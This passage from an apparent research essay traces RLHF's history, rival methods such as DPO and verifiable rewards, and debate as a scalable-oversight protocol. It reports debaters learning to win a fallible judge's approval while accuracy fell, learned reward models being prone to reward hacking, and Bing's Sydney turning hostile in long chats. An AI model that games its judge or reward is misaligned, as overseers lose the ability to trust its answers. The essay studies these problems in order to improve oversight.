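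Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled several people's judgments and gave more weight to confident people. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not help further.

Debate was less reliable for model judges. With no beliefs planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. Still, the result suggests that a protocol tested on one kind of judge may not suit another.

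Carro and colleagues also had to hold each debater to its assigned line of argument. Developers had trained these models to be truthful, so the researchers thought the debaters might otherwise drift toward the same position. As in 2024, the training that made the models usable also made them less suited to testing whether debate can expose a determined liar.

### How much of this came from RLHF

Debate's developers expected it to combine reinforcement learning with a model that predicts human verdicts. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, but its judge was an existing model given written instructions. The team collected no human verdicts for the experiment and trained no reward model on human comparisons, and its solver didn't start from an RLHF-trained chatbot. The judge, a public product, may have been trained with RLHF, but the experiment can't show whether that mattered.

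In these experiments, the case for RLHF as a stepping stone is therefore stronger for the reinforcement learning than for the human feedback. A team has to optimize a language model against a fallible judge, notice when the model exploits it, and keep training stable, all of which OpenAI's RLHF projects had dealt with. In DeepMind's run without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, a pattern similar to what Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries in 2020. This supports Christiano's argument that researchers would learn from RLHF about failures that also affect later methods. By 2026, however, they could learn many of the same lessons from AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

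Human judges are still being replaced because judging takes them so long. Even the small experiment by Wells and colleagues used about 51,000 debates over 100 training steps, which would take people about 12,800 hours to judge at 15 minutes each. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that fast human judgment is also impractical because a single attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens. They propose that people design the rules of the debate and audit its results instead of judging the outputs.

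That is a smaller role than the original proposal gave people, and the mathematics experiments don't test it. A model judge may be easy to fool in ways that people aren't, and vice versa. To find out, researchers would have to train debaters on the verdicts of people, or of a model fitted to those verdicts, and then check whether the debaters' answers had improved.

Uncheckable tasks pose a further problem, because these experiments relied on an answer key to evaluate the training. The key never set the debate rewards, but it revealed that accuracy was falling while approval rose, and it confirmed that the word limits helped. Without a key, researchers would still be suspicious of a critic that won almost every debate, but they might not notice a solver slowly learning which arguments about monetary policy appeal to a judge. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder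 to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such subjects. For future experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success with a stronger model that plays no part in training. This would catch the errors that the stronger model can recognize, but not those it shares with the training judge.

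## Whether others were inventing RLHF independently

Debate and recursive reward modeling both borrow from RLHF, but safety researchers deserve credit for this only if nobody else was about to develop something equivalent. In the discussion under his 2023 account, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later." He thought John Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Schulman was a cofounder of OpenAI and a specialist in reinforcement learning, and Christiano believed his team had built ChatGPT. Christiano was certain that somebody would have tried RLHF, so if companies had never adopted it, he expected the reason to be that cruder methods worked just as well.

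Put this way, the counterfactual claim is hard to refute. It sets no date, so a lab that first built RLHF in 2035 would satisfy it. A lab that built a good substitute would also satisfy it. Narrower questions are easier to check: whether people were already discussing the idea, whether anyone else had a small version working, and whether anyone else was close to building one on the scale of ChatGPT.

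The clearest evidence on whether others were inventing RLHF independently comes from before June 2017, when Christiano and colleagues published their experiments. Anyone who trained a model on human judgments after that could have taken the idea from them.

### The idea before 2017

People trained machines with human rewards long before RLHF. In an online argument over whether RLHF counted as an advance, one critic pointed out that the term "reinforcement learning" comes from animal training, and that a reward button pressed by a person was among the first rewards anyone considered for AI. The critic accepted that getting this to work with the largest modern models had taken real engineering.

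RLHF needs a reward model besides human feedback, and TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, already had one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, describe both TAMER and the 2017 work as learning a reward function from human feedback and using it to train a reinforcement learning system.

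From about 2011, other researchers developed preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from comparisons instead of scores. In *APRIL* (2018), Gao, Meyer and Gurevych treat the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues as one example of this approach, alongside a 2016 paper on training robots. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and thanked two specialists in the field, Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, for comments. So they could have learned about these ideas without OpenAI.

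In 2016, Artem Sokolov and colleagues proposed a framework for language tasks in which a user scores a system's output, such as a translation, or picks the better of two, and the system adjusts itself after each answer. According to Gao and colleagues, it needed at least hundreds of thousands of rounds to get close to the best output, even with a simulated user that never made mistakes. One reason was that it used each preference for only one adjustment.

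By mid-2017, researchers outside the safety teams had reward models, methods for learning from comparisons, and language systems designed to learn from users. But these language systems could not yet learn from as few judgments as real people would be willing to give.

### Small systems for translation, summaries and chat

Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University found a way to do this for translation in May 2018. An earlier project had failed to improve translations of product titles on a shopping site using 148,000 five-star ratings from users. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected the ratings were too unreliable, so they asked university students to judge 800 machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared pairs.

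They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to train the translation system. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose by more than one point. They used a reward model for much the same reason as Christiano and colleagues, to get unlimited feedback from a few human judgments.

The Heidelberg group knew about RLHF, since it cited the 2017 paper. But its stated motive came from earlier translation research, in which simulated feedback had succeeded and real ratings had failed. It also reached a different conclusion about comparisons. After correcting for each student's tendency to rate high or low, the group found that ratings were at least as consistent as comparisons and produced better reward models. The group therefore seems to have been solving its own problem, with the 2017 paper as one influence among several.

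In August 2018 Gao and colleagues presented APRIL, which summarizes a set of news articles by picking sentences from them. It works in two stages:

1. A user compares pairs of summaries, and APRIL fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, as RLHF does.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the summary that would rank highest. The reward is the share of possible summaries that a given summary beats, so one that beats 9,000 out of 10,000 would earn 0.9.

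With 10 comparisons, APRIL did at least as well as the older framework did with 100. It ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. However, a program simulated the user during training. Seven real people judged only the finished summaries on three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's every time. The same researchers' follow-up, *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, June 2019), added neural networks to the reinforcement learning and included experiments with real users.

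Researchers at MIT worked on chatbots instead, and did not fit a reward model to comparisons. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 dialogue models online over several months. They calculated rewards from users' behavior, such as how positive their replies were and how long they kept chatting. They argued that asking people to label good responses by hand would not scale. Their method is more distantly related to RLHF, but it used a KL penalty equivalent to RLHF's to keep the chatbot's language natural. Ideas were moving into OpenAI's safety team as well as out of it. The team took its KL penalty from this work and from a 2017 paper by Jaques and others that used rewards based on music theory, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* acknowledges.

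### The closest parallel

OpenAI released that paper in September 2019. In the same month, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) described a system that also learned a reward from human judgments of summaries and then used that reward to train a summarizer. OpenAI's researchers called this concurrent work.

| | OpenAI | Böhm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Up to 60,000 new choices among four summaries; 5,000 choices for simpler tasks | Existing ratings of 2,500 summaries |
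| Reward model | A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned | BERT, a smaller language model, left unchanged, with a small trained network on top |
| Part trained by reinforcement learning | All of GPT-2, writing its own text | A component that selects sentences |
| Constraint on the output | Drift penalty | A length limit in one system; a bonus for using an article's opening sentences in the other |
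| New feedback during training | Yes, with the reward model retrained 19 times | No |
| Tasks | Summaries, and continuing stories in a cheerful or vivid style | News summaries |

The core method of Böhm and colleagues was the same. The ratings they used covered five summaries of each of 500 articles, giving ten pairs per article and up to 5,000 in total. They tried fitting the reward to the scores directly and to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the pairs generally worked better. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The usual automatic measures, which count words shared with a reference summary, had a correlation of about 0.3.

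OpenAI's summaries weren't clearly better either. Its labelers preferred the first three sentences of the original to the model's summary 60% of the time for news articles and 55% of the time for Reddit posts. In the German-led project, five readers rated its summaries of 30 articles an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems. The two projects used different tests, so these figures can't be compared directly, but they don't suggest that OpenAI's summaries were much better.

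OpenAI's version was much easier to extend, though. It used reinforcement learning to change a whole language model that could write about anything, so the same procedure could later train a general assistant. The system built by Böhm and colleagues learned which sentences to pick. They expected the idea to help with translation, text simplification and dialogue, but they had left BERT unchanged because they had few ratings and because fine-tuning it on long articles would have taken a lot of computing power.

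This work doesn't cite the 2017 paper, but three of the researchers had also written APRIL, which does, so they probably knew of it. They can't have copied OpenAI's language system, because it wasn't public yet, and their project had its own public funding from Germany. The work is good evidence that the step from existing research to RLHF for language was short, but weaker evidence that researchers would have taken it just as soon without the 2017 paper.

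These groups also show few signs that they were about to build something much larger. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) warned that real-world feedback can be so noisy that a system learns nothing from it. It also complained that nobody had evaluated how reliable the preferences in OpenAI's projects were. That complaint was unfair, because OpenAI had reported how often its labelers agreed with one another and with the researchers. But people with these doubts were unlikely to invest heavily in a bigger version.

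University groups could invent RLHF, and largely did, but only a rich company could afford to build a system like ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book about OpenAI that doctoral students at top American universities considered it a luxury to have ten of the chips used for training. OpenAI had a supercomputer with 10,000 of them for GPT-3.

### How RLHF spread between labs

Several companies' systems used RLHF before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many of them appear in the *'preference learning' directory*, a long reading list on the writer Gwern's website. But the people behind these systems had close ties to the original RLHF projects.

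| System | Developer | Connection to the 2017 and 2019 papers |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021), which answers questions using a web browser | OpenAI | Same company |
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI | Grew out of Christiano's team; Jeffrey Wu worked on it and on the 2019 paper |
| An assistant trained to be helpful and harmless (2022) | Anthropic | Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the company's founders, were authors of both papers |
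| GopherCite (2022), which backs up its answers with quotations, and Sparrow (2022), a dialogue agent | DeepMind | DeepMind researchers helped write the 2017 paper; Geoffrey Irving, an author of the 2019 paper, joined in October 2019 |

The RLHF work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic grew out of a single project. DeepMind was OpenAI's partner from the start and later hired the person who had set up OpenAI's language team. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and brought their experience with them.

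Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued to Christiano in early 2023 that RLHF had not been bound to happen when it did, because no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. To change his mind, he wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano's work and opinions had not shaped.

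Habryka didn't mention Sparrow, but it would also fail his test because of DeepMind's connections. He also understated the gap. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so other labs had almost two and a half years. They didn't need to invent anything, because OpenAI had published its method in 2019 and a better version in 2020. With the first paper, it had also released code for a small model and some of the human labels. Some outside researchers were interested, and the *‘preference learning’ directory* includes a 2022 paper with benchmarks and building blocks for using reinforcement learning on language. But no large system from an unrelated lab appeared. Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, by early 2022, but one participant in the same discussion noted that Google had trained it without RLHF.

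This is fairly strong evidence that no other lab was about to build a large version. If labs didn't build one when they had the instructions, they probably wouldn't have built one any sooner without them.

It is much weaker evidence about what they would have done eventually. Before ChatGPT, few companies were trying to sell a chatbot, so few had a pressing reason to make one pleasant to use. Christiano thought that his team had done RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. Meta's release of Llama 2 in 2023, with chat models trained using RLHF, fits this prediction. But Meta had six years of published work to draw on, so its speed in 2023 is little evidence of how long it would have taken to develop RLHF on its own.

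Habryka also thought that Christiano had changed his argument. He remembered Christiano doubting that RLHF would make a big commercial difference, because if it did, people more interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering, and Christiano replied that he had always expected others to do RLHF at some point. The two positions are compatible if RLHF only became valuable once models were good enough. However, the earlier argument relies on other labs' lack of interest being a sign that RLHF wasn't worth much to them, and ChatGPT's success suggests that they may have missed an opportunity. If so, we can't assume that they would have noticed it promptly on their own.

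### Schulman's team

Schulman, Christiano's best candidate, worked at OpenAI and had easy access to the safety team's results, so his later work with RLHF isn't independent evidence either. The argument depends on what Schulman would have done without those results. Christiano pointed out that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had similar tastes in research, and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, which Christiano thought he would have done with or without RLHF.

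Schulman was certainly capable of building RLHF himself. He led the 2017 paper on proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that OpenAI's 2019 team used to train its language models. He would also have had access to the academic work on reward models and human preferences. Someone with his skills, a model like GPT-3 and a wish to make it useful would have been in a better position to build RLHF than anyone in Heidelberg or Darmstadt.

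Habryka wasn't convinced. He said that Schulman cared about safety, and guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both offered only their judgment of Schulman's character. Even if Habryka is right that Schulman might have been persuaded to stop, that doesn't show he needed the safety team's example to begin.

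### Whether the reluctance to scale matters

Hao's reporting gives another reason to doubt that RLHF was coming soon. At Google, research head Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for resources to pursue large language models, but their leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies pursued such models alongside their other research. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not commit huge sums to scaling until ChatGPT appeared.

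This is mainly evidence about model size. RLHF costs far less than training a giant language model from scratch, so a company that refuses to buy 10,000 chips might still hire 40 contractors to compare answers. Researchers worked on the method with small systems in 2018 and 2019, without committing to giant models.

Still, RLHF has little commercial value without a strong model to apply it to. If Google's and Meta's leaders didn't want to build very large language models, they also had little reason to pay to turn them into good assistants. Their reluctance would have delayed a large RLHF system at those companies, even though the method was cheap and public.

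The same reporting also complicates the argument about Schulman, because RLHF was one of OpenAI's reasons for scaling language models, and some of the same people worked on both. According to Hao, Amodei wanted better language models partly so that people could have meaningful conversations with them about human values and give them feedback. GPT-1, OpenAI's first such model, was too limited for that, so he worked with Alec Radford, who had developed it, to train larger ones. Amodei later pushed for GPT-3 to be as big as possible, and Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei and Brown had also both worked on the RLHF papers of 2017 and 2019.

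The answer depends on whether we imagine removing OpenAI's RLHF projects or the safety researchers themselves. If OpenAI had never started the projects but had still built GPT-3 in 2020, Schulman would have had a strong model that was awkward to use and a published literature on learning from human preferences. It seems likely that his team would have built RLHF or something close to it within a few years. But the counterfactual claim literally describes the absence of the safety researchers. Without them, GPT-3 might have come later or been smaller, and GPT-3's success is what drew Schulman to language models.

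OpenAI might have scaled up anyway. Radford had started the GPT line without the safety team, and Ilya Sutskever, who directed much of the company's research, was keen to test what larger models could do. But DeepMind's interest in language models also came partly from this group, since Irving arrived there with a memo arguing for them. Without these researchers, academics would still have worked on human feedback, but it is much less clear which company would have been ready to use that work on a large model.

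## How far released models have depended on RLHF

Released models can help test two more claims about RLHF. In early 2023, Christiano thought RLHF hardly mattered to AI companies' profits, because models trained to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems. If he was right, RLHF's early arrival sped up commercial AI less than critics feared, but RLHF was also less necessary as a base for later methods, since researchers could have started from supervised models. The other claim is Cotra's hope that human feedback would draw labs away from fully automated rewards.

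### What RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning

InstructGPT gives the cleanest comparison, because its supervised and RLHF versions both started from GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the RLHF version 73% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

Supervised fine-tuning had made a large difference before RLHF. Labelers judged plain GPT-3 worst, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt better, the supervised model better still, and the RLHF model best.

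The RLHF version also had more data. Both versions learned from the same example answers, but only the RLHF version learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI could have spent the same money on more examples for the supervised model, which would presumably have closed some of the gap, but probably not all of it, judging by the book-summary project, where RLHF did better with less labor.

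RLHF took little computing compared with pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. The company also had to pay labelers, but with costs this low, even a modest improvement would justify the expense for a company with paying customers.

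RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage.

### Two commercial models from 2022

Two of OpenAI's models from 2022 look like a natural experiment. OpenAI trained both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from the same GPT-3.5 base model, but used supervised fine-tuning for the first and RLHF for the second. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest.

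In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-002, a supervised model, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most tasks and worse on a few. For example, text-davinci-002 correctly judged whether a laptop review was positive or negative about a particular feature 86% of the time, compared with 84% for text-davinci-003, but the gap disappeared when the prompt included three worked examples. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like without directly improving its performance.

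But these tests have right answers that a program can score, and most of OpenAI's customers wanted help with other kinds of tasks. About 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. A model can write emails that people would rather send without being any better at classifying reviews.

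The two models were also more alike than you would expect from their labels. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Some researchers count this as a form of reinforcement learning because it makes the outputs people rated highest more likely. But the method used no reward model to extend those ratings to new outputs, and the model learned nothing from the outputs people disliked. OpenAI also warned that its models might differ in their training data, so we can't attribute every difference between the two to the training method.

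Even close observers had trouble telling RLHF's effects from those of other training methods. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in text-davinci-002's answers. A developer who used OpenAI's models most days saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003. Another user, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its release day. Both could be right if RLHF helped more with conversation than with single tasks, but ChatGPT was also trained specifically for chat.

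### Instruction tuning and LIMA

Other labs taught models to follow instructions without any reinforcement learning. For FLAN (2021), Google took existing datasets for tasks such as translation and classification, rewrote them as instructions, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) lists FLAN's scores alongside those of text-davinci-003 and LaMDA-PT, the model Google started from. These are scores out of 100, without worked examples in the prompt:

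| Task | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 22.7 | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| Reading comprehension, some questions unanswerable | 11.1 | 44.2 | 76.5 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 35.7 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 53.7 | 69.1 | 74.5 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 76.9 | 94.3 | 92.5 |

Supervised training accounts for all of the improvement from the first column to the second. The difference between FLAN and text-davinci-003 is harder to interpret, because their base models differed as well as their training.

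Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the FLAN data, and separately on a similar collection called T0. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. OpenAI's own supervised model, trained without RLHF, also beat both versions, about 70% and 73% of the time. It differed from them mainly in its training examples, which resembled customers' requests. Better examples therefore improved the results about as much as adding RLHF did.

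In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), from Meta and several universities, used supervised learning to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. They asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of commercial chatbots on 300 prompts.

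| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor. Zhou and colleagues took the results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, RLHF is an expensive way to teach style and format. But *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that simple methods work to some extent, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial.

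LIMA is good evidence that, by the spring of 2023, a well-resourced lab could compete with text-davinci-003 without RLHF. It doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA, because the rival products had different base models. Human ratings also helped select the training examples. Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each Stack Exchange question and required a score of at least 10 from the site's users.

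A product also has to avoid bad answers. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. Just 13 of its training examples dealt with such requests, and more would probably have helped, but a company with millions of users could not have released it in that state.

### The dispute over Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and users soon discovered its code name, Sydney. In long conversations it repeated itself, made romantic advances and turned hostile toward people who tried to manipulate it. Microsoft limited the length of conversations in response.

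Habryka thought this might be new evidence in his argument with Christiano. If the guesses about Sydney's training were right, Microsoft had used the next best alternative to RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts, and had ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable. Users of the forum 4chan had been playing with ChatGPT for a while too, with much less disastrous results. Habryka expected Microsoft to need RLHF to fix Sydney.

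The opposing explanation was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. This fits Christiano's view that good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF for ChatGPT. Neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA had been through RLHF, yet neither repeated itself as Sydney did. Habryka found it plausible that poor data was to blame but remained skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with more supervised training alone, the failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

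Nobody in the argument knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney. An outside commentator theorized that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, citing Sydney's behavior, the rush to release it within three months of ChatGPT, and a Microsoft safety lead's detailed description of the work, which mentioned fine-tuning and filters but not reinforcement learning. Parts of the theory held up. Microsoft later confirmed that the underlying model was an early version of GPT-4, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. But a later account in *The New Yorker* explicitly mentioned RLHF.

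Sydney's behavior had other possible causes. A Microsoft manager blamed some of the arguments on a fault in how the system labeled each speaker, which led the model to continue the user's side of a quarrel. Sydney could also search the web, where it found articles about its own bad behavior. We can learn little about RLHF from Sydney because it differed from ChatGPT in so many ways, though it shows that a strong base model and hasty fine-tuning were not enough.

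One participant suggested, as a compromise, that RLHF may have only a modest effect on the quality of a model's good answers and a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones. This would explain why standard tests found so little difference between OpenAI's two models. The evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. On a test of toxic language, human raters judged the supervised version the least toxic of the three they compared, but they also liked its answers least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate answers. The test also used fixed prompts, whereas Sydney's worst behavior occurred in long conversations with people who were provoking it.

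### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to learn from human comparisons without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from RLHF's usual objective, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. For any reward r, the model that does this best has a known form:

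π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so calculating it is impractical, and the formula is hard to use directly. But it can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the model:

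r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels out. Putting the result into the usual reward-model loss gives:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can calculate. In the earlier example of two summaries of a long email, if β is 0.1 and training has so far made the preferred summary 20 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one half as likely, their implied rewards are 0.30 and −0.07. The model then predicts a 59% chance that a person picks the first, which gives a loss of 0.53, and the next update will widen the gap between the two rewards. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get larger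 updates than pairs it ranks correctly.

Developers can therefore train a model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without training a separate reward model or having the language model write new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as ordinary RLHF for controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing, and answering single questions.

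Direct preference optimization (DPO) partly supports Christiano's guess that simpler alternatives might work just as well, since it needs no reinforcement learning. But it still needs preference comparisons, and it was developed from RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues started with RLHF's objective, statistical model and kind of data, and looked for a simpler way to train. Someone might have found the method without RLHF, since both the drift penalty and the Bradley–Terry model had already been used outside safety research, but they would have needed a reason to combine them.

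Meta's Llama models show how quickly developers took up the simpler approach. Lambert and Timbers (2026) report in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that Llama 2 went through several rounds of RLHF with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A year later, Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of a different process. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta used these for supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization. Llama 3 had no reinforcement learning of the usual kind, because the reward model only filtered answers, but every round still depended on a model of people's preferences.

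Developers could replace the reinforcement learning in RLHF, at least for chatbots in 2024, but found it harder to do without the preference data. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also included a stage of direct preference optimization in its Tülu 3 models that year, and Lambert and Timbers describe companies with unpublished recipes as using many stages of RLHF. If supervised fine-tuning alone had worked nearly as well, some of these developers would probably have skipped the extra stages.

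### The return of automated rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Lambert and Timbers call its recipe a big change because it relied mainly on large-scale training with verifiable rewards, and used supervised fine-tuning to pass on and refine what the model had learned.

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without example answers or human comparisons. A program checked each final answer, and the model learned to produce reasoning that led to correct ones. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

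Training with verifiable rewards can use the same objective as RLHF, with the reward model's score replaced by the result of a check, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lab that had used RLHF to train language models could therefore adapt much of its software and experience to verifiable rewards. RLHF may have made automated rewards easier to adopt, which is the opposite of what Cotra hoped for.

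Most of the recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe from the following year and a half also center on reinforcement learning:

| Model | Developer and date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on reasoning; fine-tuning on selected outputs; more reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, December 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning; direct preference optimization; verifiable rewards |
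| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, January 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning on text; reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, combined into one |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft, June 2026 | Three specialist rounds of reinforcement learning; fine-tuning on their outputs; a final round |

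The specialist approach is the newest. Training one model on mathematics, programming and agent tasks together is expensive, and improving it on one eventually makes it worse at another. Some developers therefore train a separate model for each subject, usually with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each word toward the one the relevant specialist would give. This last step uses no reward, so whatever the final model learns about people's preferences has to come from the specialists or from earlier training.

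R1-Zero's training was close, at least in method, to the fully automated training Cotra had worried about. But DeepSeek used R1-Zero mainly to give R1 useful reasoning, and R1 also had supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek brought back reward models for requests with no checkable answer. So labs have not fully adopted the approach she feared.

It's hard to credit this to a change of culture, though, because a company that cared only about making a good product would also have kept learned preferences for tasks it had no way to check. If a lab had chosen human feedback for programming or mathematics training despite having a reliable check, that would be evidence of a cultural shift, but nothing in these recipes suggests that any lab did.

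### What human judgment still does

Many tasks can't be checked automatically. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and designing scientific experiments as examples, and note that developers still rely heavily on experts' labels, models' ratings, or both. Experts are expensive, and the model has often changed by the time their labels arrive, so the labels describe outputs it would no longer produce. Models rate outputs instantly but can be inconsistent and easy to fool.

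Anthropic was early to use AI feedback in a product. In its method, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The version of Claude that Zhou and colleagues compared with LIMA in April 2023 was trained partly this way. The method still relied on human feedback because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the models that supply such judgments have themselves been trained on people's preferences. But instead of making thousands of separate choices for the new model, people contributed a short text and their feedback from an earlier round of training.

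More recent methods give the judge a detailed scoring guide, or rubric. For the dam report, an engineer might write five questions, such as whether the report states its assumptions about the soil and whether each calculation uses the right value. A model then answers them for every report, and a report that passes four out of five earns 0.8. Elasky and colleagues observe that such methods often bring back human experts to write the rubrics and choose the data.

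A rubric that one engineer writes in an afternoon can guide training on thousands of reports. But like the official who never thinks to ask about the seasons, the engineer can leave that question out, and then a report loses no marks for ignoring the wet ground. Even if the rubric includes the question, the model judge still has to detect that page 40 contradicts page 212.

Direct human comparisons now have a narrower role than they had in InstructGPT. They remain useful for tone, helpfulness and other matters of taste, where people's preferences are what the developer wants to measure. Developers also use them to train and test model judges. Because people can evaluate most of these tasks themselves, the comparisons do little to extend oversight to tasks that people can't evaluate.

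### Whether any lab trains this way with scalable oversight

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF "an important building block" for proposals to align superhuman systems, citing the papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. None of the recipes that Lambert and Timbers describe includes any of these methods. No lab appears to have said publicly that it used one to train a released general-purpose model, although the companies with the strongest models publish much less about their training than the developers in the table.

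Some current techniques resemble the three proposals, so it helps to be clear about what is missing:

- When a model scores answers against principles or a rubric, that is ordinary AI feedback. Debate would also need a second system that earns its reward by exposing errors in the answer.
- In the Llama 3 cycle, a reward model picks the best of several answers and the model learns to imitate it. The loop looks a little like amplification, but nobody splits a hard question into easier ones. Combining specialists doesn't do so either.
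- Repeated rounds of RLHF become recursive reward modeling only if models from earlier rounds help people judge the later ones.

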